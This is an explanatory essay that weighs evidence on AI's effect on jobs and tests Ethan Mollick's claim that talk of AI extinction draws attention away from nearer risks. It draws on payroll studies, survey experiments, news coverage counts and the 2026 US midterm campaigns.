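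McKinsey's 89 per cent is the least representative number in the table. More than a third of the respondents whose company size McKinsey reports work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue, and an organisation counts as using AI if a single department uses it regularly. McKinsey also sells advice on adopting AI. Its survey is more useful for comparing years, or comparing answers to different questions.

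For a question about jobs, how much a company uses AI matters more than whether it does. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) found that 57 per cent of firms using AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Gallup found that only 14 per cent of employees at organisations with AI strongly agree that it has transformed how work gets done there. These findings fit Mollick's complaint in *The Overhang* that people are barely using what existing models can do.

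### Why so little of it reaches profits

In McKinsey's survey, 80 per cent of people who use AI at work say it has made them more productive. Only 37 per cent of respondents say AI has added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier.

The hours that people save may be too few to show up. In a survey by Lazer and colleagues, a third of workers said AI saves them at least one hour a week, including the 9 per cent of workers who said at least eight. Among 100 workers, that is at least 24 × 1 + 9 × 8 = 96 hours a week, or 2.4 per cent of their time if they each work 40 hours. The true total could be higher, because these are minimums, or lower, because people are bad at judging their own savings, as METR's programmers showed. Either way, an hour saved adds to profit only if the company fills it with useful work or stops paying for it.

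How people use AI also limits the savings. Kemp (2026) writes in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration or mental effort.

About 6 per cent of McKinsey's respondents report much better results, attributing at least 5 per cent of operating profit to AI and calling its value significant. Most of them use AI to pursue growth or innovation as well as to cut costs, and nearly three quarters have fundamentally redesigned their workflows, compared with a quarter of the others. This gives some support to Mollick's remark about competitive advantage. But the group has only 92 members, and well-run companies may be good at both redesigning work and making money.

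The same survey can be used to check what executives tell Mollick. In 2025, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14 per cent said it had. Even so, the share expecting a reduction in the next year rose to 39 per cent, while 43 per cent expected little or no change.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. In recent years, US employers have typically laid off or dismissed more than 1.5 million people a month in total.

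The count includes a job only if a company announced a layoff and named AI as the reason. It therefore misses vacancies that companies don't advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It may also include jobs that AI didn't replace, since investors would rather hear that a company is adopting AI than that it hired too many people. Some companies may be cutting staff to pay for AI rather than because AI is doing the employees' work, as Andy Challenger, whose firm tracks announced job cuts, pointed out in April.

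The monthly figures vary widely. Challenger's firm recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40 per cent of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. A few large announcements and changes in how companies explain their cuts probably account for much of the difference, since AI's ability to replace people can hardly have fallen that much in five months.

Goldman also used a model to estimate a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries as of June. The bank sees the damage in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. In August it still described the effects as "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*).

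Construction work linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its usual trend since 2022. Subtracting the 208,000 layoffs from this figure does not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoffs are announced cuts and the construction figure is an estimated departure from a trend. The construction jobs also end when the buildings are finished, and a laid-off graphic designer is unlikely to become an electrician quickly.

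The national jobs report for November showed a loss of 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, and the government lowered its figures for September and October by a combined 78,000. The margin of error on a monthly change is more than 100,000 jobs, so the true change could easily have been a gain, and nothing in the total points to AI as the cause.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

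The most closely watched evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. Three economists at Stanford University used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, divided them into five equal groups, and compared the groups' employment since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

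In the latest revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses. By June 2026 employment in their sample had risen by about 6 per cent overall, and by about 4 per cent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The economists therefore say that employment in the exposed jobs is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 against 110, from a starting point of 100). Older workers show no comparable gap.

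Companies are hiring fewer of these young people, not firing them at a higher rate, so the decline would hardly appear in a count of layoffs. It also barely affects the national total. Workers of this age make up less than 10 per cent of the sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups. An 11 per cent fall among young workers in those groups removes at most 0.6 per cent of all jobs.

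The study's earlier estimates were smaller. The first version, in 2025, gave a decline of 13 per cent, and the November version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) gave 16. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 19 per cent because they adjusted for what was happening at each firm. By the newer, simpler measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025, so it has grown by four points in about a year. The economists prefer this measure because it needs no modelling choices. They also acknowledge, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the firm-adjusted estimates became more sensitive to how they set up the calculation after they improved their data.

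### AI, interest rates or something else

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Companies hire less when borrowing is expensive, and beginners depend on hiring more than other workers do. The pandemic had also disrupted schooling and moved many office jobs home.

One way to separate these causes is to compare people within the same firm in the same month. If a firm short of cash cuts exposed jobs by 15 per cent and other jobs by 10, only the extra five points count. Using this method, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that the decline for young workers becomes significant only in 2024. They accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. An AI effect is also more plausible from 2024 than earlier, since few companies can have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot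 within weeks of its release.

Another way is to compare occupations that are alike in some other respect. The economists took estimates of how strongly each occupation reacts to interest rates, how often its job advertisements offer remote work, and what share of its workers have degrees. They then asked how much of the gap remained between the most and least exposed fifths:

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
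|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Jobs that depend heavily on them, such as construction, tend to be ones AI can't do. The measure is imperfect, though, because it predates 2020 and doesn't distinguish young workers from old.

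Adjusting for education halves the gap, but the reason is unclear. Graduate jobs may be suffering for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the smaller number is the better estimate. Or AI may be replacing the textbook knowledge that new graduates bring, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly −19 to +3 points, which includes zero.

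The pandemic doesn't seem to fully explain the decline in exposed jobs for young people. These jobs did unusually well in 2020, then fell back to about their earlier position by November 2022. They have since dropped about 17 points below it.

A more serious problem is that ADP's clients may not represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 in a large national survey, where the true gap could have been zero. The payroll sample contains too many large firms, and its main version follows only firms that stayed in the data throughout. AI is probably part of the reason beginners are struggling in these jobs, but 19 per cent is a poor estimate of its effect on them nationally.

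### Studies that find little effect

The best-known study on the other side is *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard. They surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including accounting, teaching and programming, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared chatbot users with non-users in similar jobs, before and after the tools arrived. This comparison removes the effect of a rise in interest rates if it affects both groups equally. They found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out an average effect larger than 1 per cent. Users reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, close to the minimum implied by the American survey.

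In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of occupations in the United States had changed only slightly faster since ChatGPT's release than it did in the early years of the internet. Part of that change began before the release. Their method can't isolate AI's effect, but it would have shown a sudden upheaval.

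These results conflict with the payroll study less than the headlines suggest, since all three find no general loss of jobs. The Danish study mostly followed people who already had jobs, so it was less suited to detecting graduates who weren't hired. Its data also end in 2024, before the agents that led Mollick to change his book's title, so its reassuring result applies only to chatbots.

It may also be too early to judge Mollick's view that jobs evolve gradually. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman economist Joseph Briggs's finding that companies have historically delayed automation layoffs until recessions. Years of slow change could then end in a few months of heavy job losses. The people who lose their jobs may not be young, either. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's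 finding that workers aged 35 and over have suffered most after such layoffs. Trouble finding work therefore affects older people who have been laid off as well as young people looking for a first job.

### One program, two uses

Whether AI automates or augments a task depends on the user as much as on the software. An insurance clerk who pastes a customer's complaint into Claude, asks for a reply and sends it has automated the task. A colleague who writes her own reply and asks Claude what the customer might misunderstand has used the same software to augment her work.

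Anthropic tries to measure the difference between automation and augmentation in its Economic Index, which uses Claude to classify samples of conversations. Roughly, a conversation counts as automation if the user hands the task to Claude, and as augmentation if the user learns something, works on the task with Claude or has it check a draft. Anthropic then matches the conversations to occupations to see which jobs get more of each.

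Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared these records with the payroll data. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 10 per cent for each standard deviation of extra automation. Augmentation had no clear effect on their employment, but it was associated with 2.4 per cent higher employment for workers aged 41 to 49. Interest rates or remote work wouldn't be expected to produce this pattern, so it is some of the best evidence that AI itself is involved. So far only older workers appear to gain from augmentation, which is less encouraging for beginners than Mollick's preference for it might suggest.

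The records describe conversations, though, so they don't show what happens to jobs. If the second clerk's letters improve so much that half as many customers write back, the company may need fewer clerks, even though she only used AI to help her. Automation can also leave jobs unaffected. Mollick had agents do nearly all the work of building a map of travel times, which the index would probably count as automation, but nobody lost work because he would never have paid people to make that map. Conjuring, his most powerful way of using AI, is therefore hard to reconcile with a policy against automation unless the policy is based on effects on employment rather than on how people give instructions.

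### How the same gain can add or remove jobs

The *elasticity of demand* measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. If a 1 per cent price cut leads them to buy about 2 per cent more, the elasticity is 2.

In a hypothetical translation business, 100 translators each complete ten documents a week at $100 per document. AI lets each of them complete 12.5. If wages are the only cost and stay the same, a document now costs $80 to produce, and competition pushes the price down to that level. Employment changes by a factor of *g*^(*ε* − 1), where *g* is the factor by which output per worker rises (here 1.25) and *ε* is the price elasticity of demand.

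| Elasticity | Documents ordered per week | Translators needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,118 | 89 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,563 | 125 |

The technology is the same in every row. If customers translate only what the law requires, they will order few extra documents, and 11 translators will lose their jobs. If the lower price leads small exporters to translate their catalogues for the first time, the business will hire 25 more translators. If the business faces no competition and keeps charging $100, orders will stay at 1,000 and it will need only 80 translators, whatever the elasticity.

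This is a reason to be careful with the word "augmentation". All the translators in the table still translate, with AI's help, yet employment can rise or fall. Demand can also change over time, since a business that has translated its entire catalogue doesn't need to translate it again.

### Policies that would favour augmentation

Mollick named no particular policy to Mills, but economists have proposed several.

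The most developed idea is to change how governments tax labour and capital. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that the United States taxed labour at more than 25 per cent, but software and equipment at about 5 per cent after the tax cuts of 2017. Such a gap can make automation profitable even when it uses more resources than employing a person. If a task costs $50 in wages or $55 in software, a person is cheaper. A tax of 25 per cent on the wages and 5 per cent on the software raises those costs to $62.50 and $57.75, so the company automates. Lower payroll taxes or higher taxes on capital would reduce the distortion.

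The main objection is that a tax on software would treat the two insurance clerks' cases alike. It would also make augmentation more expensive and discourage investment that raises wages. Slower tax write-offs for equipment would miss much of the AI that office workers use, because many companies rent AI by subscription and can deduct the fees from their taxable profit at once, just as they deduct wages. Cutting payroll taxes avoids both problems, but the government would have to find another way to pay for the pensions and health care that those taxes fund.

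A narrower measure is to subsidise the wages of beginners, the group for whom the evidence of harm is strongest. But the government would also pay for people whom companies would have hired anyway. If it pays $5,000 for each of 100 new employees and 90 of them would have been hired without the subsidy, each additional job costs $50,000.

Governments could also fund research into AI meant to help workers, as Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson recommend in *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023). They want tools that would let workers such as nurses and electricians take on more expert work. But officials would have to guess how employers will use a tool before it exists. A program that helps nurses diagnose patients could lead one hospital to give nurses more responsibility and another to employ fewer doctors.

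The same three economists want workers to have more say in how their employers introduce technology. This proposal comes closest to Mollick's complaint that public discussion of AI leaves out workers and managers. The clerks probably know better than any tax official which parts of their work are worth keeping. But only people who already have jobs get a say, and they could reasonably agree to let AI do the work of next year's trainees.

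## Does talk of extinction draw attention from other AI risks?

A policy that favours augmentation needs lawmakers and voters who are willing to discuss it, and Mollick fears that they are preoccupied with extinction. When Mills asked him about researchers who warn of existential risk, he said, "Obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," but he worried that the focus on it "is stealing all the attention". He said he was really worried about "1,000 other things" that are already going to happen, starting with jobs. He thinks that if the panic about AI becomes a panic about everyone dying, people won't be able to talk about anything else.

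The phrase "doomsday hype" comes from Axios's headline. In the published interview, Mollick doesn't call the fear of extinction hype or say it is mistaken. He also wants more discussion of what AI could do for schools and health care, so in his view talk of extinction draws attention from AI's possible benefits as well as its other risks.

Mollick's September complaint about "a sole focus on future AIs" was milder than his November remark, which is a factual claim about where attention goes and could be wrong. The September complaint is hard to dispute, because a sole focus on anything leaves out the rest. In the same September post, *The Overhang*, he traced the worries about AI to one cause: human institutions work too slowly to keep up with it.

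### The September alarm

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and can improve itself. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, rather than fake. He thinks researchers can see the danger but carry on because they believe a rival will move faster if they stop, and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

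Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI to pursue what people actually want.) He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His post had 37.2 million views by the next day, according to a screenshot in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). Coxon told CNN that the human species might not be here in five years. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower progress, and President Trump had complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI.

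Mollick's interview appeared less than eight weeks after the resignation. He may have been right that talk of extinction was displacing other worries that autumn, even if it has not usually done so.

### What the argument requires

Critics have argued since at least 2023 that extinction distracts people from other risks. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) calls this the Distraction Argument. It consists of four steps, each of which could fail:

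| Step | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Attention is limited | Editors, voters and lawmakers can't simply add a new subject to the old ones |
| Extinction takes a growing share | It fills more of the discussion of AI than before |
| Other AI risks get less | The extra attention comes from those risks, not from unrelated subjects, and discussion of AI isn't growing fast enough to make up for it |
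| Policy suffers | Lawmakers act on what gets attention, and measures against extinction do little for jobs or schools |

A front page has one lead story, and a committee can hold only so many hearings, but the amount of attention that goes to AI isn't fixed. An article about extinction might replace one about biased hiring software, or one about an unrelated subject such as football.

A larger share of coverage for extinction therefore doesn't have to mean less coverage of other risks. Suppose a newspaper publishes 100 articles a month about AI, and 10 per cent concern extinction. That leaves 90 about other risks. If extinction's share rises to 40 per cent while the total doubles to 200, the newspaper publishes 120 articles about other risks. With the same rise in share, coverage of other risks would fall only if the total grew by less than half.

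It is also unclear whether attention to extinction leads policymakers to neglect other risks, because some measures address both. If a law requires companies to test their models before release and report accidents, inspectors can look for both bioweapons advice and bad advice to teenagers. But a limit on the computing power used to train new models would not help a school whose pupils already copy their homework from existing models.

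Two columns from September make roughly Mollick's point. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that people who blindly believe predictions of doom will miss real risks, such as economic or social upheaval. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, is harsher and argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable as commentators on AI. Mollick's argument doesn't depend on that claim, since he can accept that Hubinger may be right and still think the other subjects get too little time.

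### Does fear of extinction help AI companies?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, goes much further than Mollick. He defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepts that people at AI companies believe what they say. But he thinks a decade of warnings has mainly made the leading companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" each time someone predicts the end of humanity. If he is right, the warnings help cause one of the present dangers, the concentration of power in a few firms.

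He also rejects the prediction itself. He argues that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over, someone would still have to explain how it would kill everyone, and he says he has never seen a sophisticated answer.

In a *Fortune* article, *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Michael Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, makes the related argument that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Companies that need enormous investment have to sell a technology that seems enormously powerful, he says, and nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end civilisation. He adds that such a technology would also seem able to handle routine work such as email.

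It's hard to show how much money warnings of extinction bring in, though they plausibly impress some investors. Investors also have more ordinary reasons to invest, such as revenue growth. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, more than 14 times the figure a year earlier. In their television commercials, companies apparently prefer to promise convenience. Serazio studied more than 70 commercials for AI and found themes that included efficiency and empowerment for entrepreneurs.

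If AI executives' warnings are a sales pitch, they seem to have backfired with voters. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Trump’s AI stance is politically toxic*, cite September polling in which 60 per cent of the electorate thought the executives were telling the truth about real dangers, and the same share wanted to slow development even if China got ahead.

Other critics stress a different benefit to the companies. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* summarises a 2024 blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that talk of extinction lets companies look safety-minded while easing the pressure on them to fix the harm they do now. This serves Mollick's purposes better than Marcus's argument because it explains how policy could suffer even if newspapers kept covering everything. A company that publishes a long plan for preventing catastrophe may seem responsible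 in general, and lawmakers may then ask it fewer questions about how its chatbots affect children.

### Why others want more talk of extinction

Some people who fear extinction reply that worrying about one AI risk leads people to worry more about others. Someone who learns that a company can't fully control its models has a new reason to doubt that company's assurances about bias or children's safety. In June 2023, *Nature* told readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them.

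Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think that talk of extinction distracts from other AI risks. He thinks it has distracted neither individuals nor the campaigners who influence policy. In his view, campaigners against extinction and campaigners against present harms have often benefited from each other's work since 2023, although they generally don't want to work together.

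Hubinger's position implies that extinction deserves even more attention, because Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and isn't clearly on track to have one, though he believes the company is trying its best. With about eight billion people alive, a 10 per cent chance of extinction corresponds to 800 million expected deaths, and even a 0.1 per cent chance corresponds to eight million. Heavy news coverage won't persuade someone who accepts either number that extinction gets too much attention.

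Much of the disagreement over whether talk of extinction is a distraction is therefore about how likely extinction is. Nearly any attention to the risk is wasted if it is close to zero, as Marcus thinks it is for the near future, but other subjects should give way somewhat if it exceeds 10 per cent. Hubinger's figure is a personal estimate, and there is no record of past extinctions to check it against.

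The best case for Mollick's view is that an extra hour of attention may do more good when given to a smaller risk. Another article about extinction may add little when there are already many, while the first serious article about how a hospital assigns its nurses after buying an AI system may change what the hospital does. This argument holds even if Hubinger's figure is right.

### What happened when people read about extinction

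The most direct test is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part twice, so there were 10,800 participants in all.

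Participants in three groups each saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about AI as an existential threat, another only about its immediate dangers, and the third only about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times* to keep political slant and differences in style from affecting the answers.

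Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on three measures. *Capability* was how far AI would cause or be capable of causing each outcome. *Likelihood* was the chance of the outcome occurring within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it did. The first experiment measured only capability. The researchers then realised that this question might mix up likelihood and impact, so they asked about each separately in the second experiment and about all three measures in the last.

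The headlines about extinction did what one would expect to people's views of extinction. They raised the rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. If extinction talk crowds out other worries, the same headlines should have lowered the ratings for immediate harms:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted *P* |
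|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(The *P* value is low when chance alone would seldom produce such a large change. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and among 69 tests of effects that don't exist, three or four would pass that threshold by luck.)

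Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is statistically significant. The one decrease, in perceived impact in the second experiment, narrowly missed significance. Such a fall is conceivable, since losing a job may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity, but it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which is negligible. The figures for the third experiment also imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

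Participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In the third experiment, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than a catastrophe, and they rated those harms as more likely. This held even in the group that had just read about extinction. Participants rated the two kinds of risk about equal in impact, which is odd if one takes the question literally, because human extinction would presumably have a greater impact than harms such as job losses. They may have had trouble taking seriously an outcome they thought improbable.

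### What ratings can't measure

These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias, misinformation or unemployment. They are weaker evidence about attention, because a participant can give every risk nine out of ten, whereas an editor can't put every story at the top of the page. In the first two experiments the researchers also asked people to rank outcomes, which forces a choice, but their main test of the distraction hypothesis uses the separate ratings.

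The participants also read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas Mollick is talking about months in which the subject comes up on television, in parliament and at dinner. Repetition could strengthen the effect, or people could tire of the subject and return to their usual concerns. The fieldwork took place more than two years before Coxon resigned, when warnings were less frequent and came less often from people inside the companies.

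Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of present ones. Her use of "automatically" allows that newsrooms, funders and legislatures may still make that trade-off. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 review, interprets the experiments the same way. It contrasts them with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. A civil servant writing such a plan may still worry about those harms but leave them out because the minister asked for a paper on superintelligence.

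Later studies have tested related questions, but none appears to repeat the experiments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard book talk. The median estimate of existential risk from AI developed without restraint rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and afterwards 96 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who knew less about the subject changed their views more. The audience had chosen to attend, and the reported changes concern only existential risk. The study therefore shows that talk of extinction can persuade people, but not that it draws attention away from other AI risks.

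Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises more reliably when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaign and advocacy organisations, which have a practical interest in what moves people. If they are right, talk of extinction draws little public attention away from other risks. But their paper also contains a version of Mollick's worry, because they think campaigns built on extinction have failed to get people to act for long. Such campaigns could take up months of publicity without winning voters who will press for a law of any kind.

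### Where attention has gone since 2023

The first big wave of extinction warnings came in the spring of 2023, after the release of GPT-4. In May, leading scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If these warnings had drawn attention from other AI risks, the effects should have appeared within the year.

Talk of extinction in spring 2023 mostly didn't draw attention from other AI risks. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" were higher after that spring than in the months before it, though searches for "lethal autonomous weapons" fell. The Ford Foundation increased its funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies AI's existing harms, from $1 million over three years in 2021 (about $333,000 a year) to $1.1 million over two years in August 2023 ($550,000 a year). President Biden's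 executive order on AI in October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks.

Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is the best example on the other side. Three of its four round tables on risk covered subjects connected to catastrophe, and only one dealt with democracy, human rights and fairness. An international meeting is a natural place to discuss dangers that cross borders, and the organisers said other bodies were already working on the rest. But ministers have limited time for summits, and extinction got most of the agenda at this one.

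These are weak indicators. Searches for AI ethics could have risen because ChatGPT made people curious about AI, and they might have risen further without the warnings. Grants also take months to arrange, so they would be slow to show any effect. The indicators do rule out a sudden collapse of interest in present harms.

Counts of news coverage are more direct evidence. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted articles from the United States, Britain, India, Israel, South Africa and Australia by the AI risks they covered. Socioeconomic and environmental risks received the most coverage. Among American outlets, left-leaning ones wrote most about those same risks, while right-leaning ones wrote most about criminals and other malicious users. Across news outlets in 27 countries, existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, behind societal, legal, content-related and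 cognitive risks and ahead of environmental ones.

So extinction was not taking "all the attention" in those samples. The six-country count dates from 2025, however, and a count of articles published between September and November 2026 could look quite different. It would also need to include totals, not just shares. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD working paper, sorts reports of AI harm into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some shares rise and others fall, as they must when they add up to 100 per cent, so a falling share for privacy, say, wouldn't show that newspapers had printed fewer articles about it.

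Specialists hadn't agreed that extinction was the main risk either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts to choose the three of 24 risks that most worried them for the years up to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of them, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 per cent and disinformation with 22.1 per cent. If the choices had been spread evenly, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent. The question covered only five years, which favours nearer dangers, and the results came out in June, before the alarm.

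### The 2026 midterm elections

The American midterms on 3 November are a better test, because they came eight weeks after Coxon's resignation and candidates had to choose what to talk about.

In the September polls that Hashim and colleagues collected for Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity", and 80 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause mass unemployment. The 17-point gap means little because the questions came from different pollsters and used different wording. Both results still fit the Zurich experiments, since fear of extinction and fear for jobs were both widespread.

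Neither fear made AI a leading issue. In an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena, fewer than 0.5 per cent of voters named AI or data centres as the most important issue for their vote, while 22 per cent named the economy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3 per cent named AI as the country's most important problem. If voters gave too little attention to jobs and schools in the age of AI, it was mainly because they were concerned about the price of groceries and rent. Talk of extinction can hardly explain all of that neglect, since voters gave so little attention to AI as a whole.

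Candidates mostly campaigned on immediate concerns. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to its clients, lists job losses, rising electricity bills that voters blame on data centres, and the safety of children who use chatbots. Hashim and colleagues found that in almost half of the key contests, the messages the Democrats' House campaign committee published for its allies mentioned AI and data centres, particularly tax breaks for developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among the subjects of Democrats' advertising spending, ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction, and the newsletter treats it as a striking exception.

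Observers disagree about how much any of this affected the result. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to growing anxiety about AI and technology. Either way, the campaign is strong evidence against Mollick's claim as it applies to electoral politics, because even after two months of extraordinary publicity about extinction, politicians seeking votes talked about bills, jobs and children. The publicity may even have helped them by making voters more receptive to any complaint about AI companies.

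The campaign left out much of what Mollick cares about. Promises to stop AI from taking jobs and to protect children from chatbots don't address how to encourage augmentation or how teachers should use AI in lessons. But talk of extinction probably didn't push these subjects out. They are complicated and make poor advertisements, so candidates would probably have avoided them anyway.

### Which laws get written

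Legislatures have acted on both kinds of risk. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That September, California's legislature passed a law on companion chatbots, meant partly to protect children, and another that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Concern about catastrophe may have drawn some attention from children's safety there, but not enough to stop either bill.

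Current harms and more extreme risks both drew political attention in the autumn of 2026. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in one October week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, and a White House task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biological threats and control of AI models. On election day, voters passed more than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

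Mollick's claim looks most plausible for upcoming laws. Hashim expects Congress to pass tough safety standards early in 2027, with compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models. In November 2026, California's proposals included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI companies, and Representative Lori Trahan added a new category of catastrophic risk, from AI that improves itself, to her federal bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report both in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, and describe a growing fear in AI policy circles that it may be too late to avert disaster. People in those circles draft the bills, so their focus matters more than the average voter's.

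Congress's investigations may have a similar emphasis. WilmerHale predicts that oversight will focus on chip exports, military uses, cyberattacks and how companies test and monitor their models, with less attention to bias. Job losses, which were prominent in the campaign, are not on that list. But the list reflects concern about national security more than fear of extinction, so a senator who had never thought about superintelligence could have chosen much the same topics.

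Supporters of legislation on catastrophic risk also have an advantage that has little to do with publicity, because they have already drafted bills. The economists' proposals for favouring augmentation all have serious drawbacks, so even if talk of extinction stopped, a committee would still need a workable bill on augmentation to discuss.
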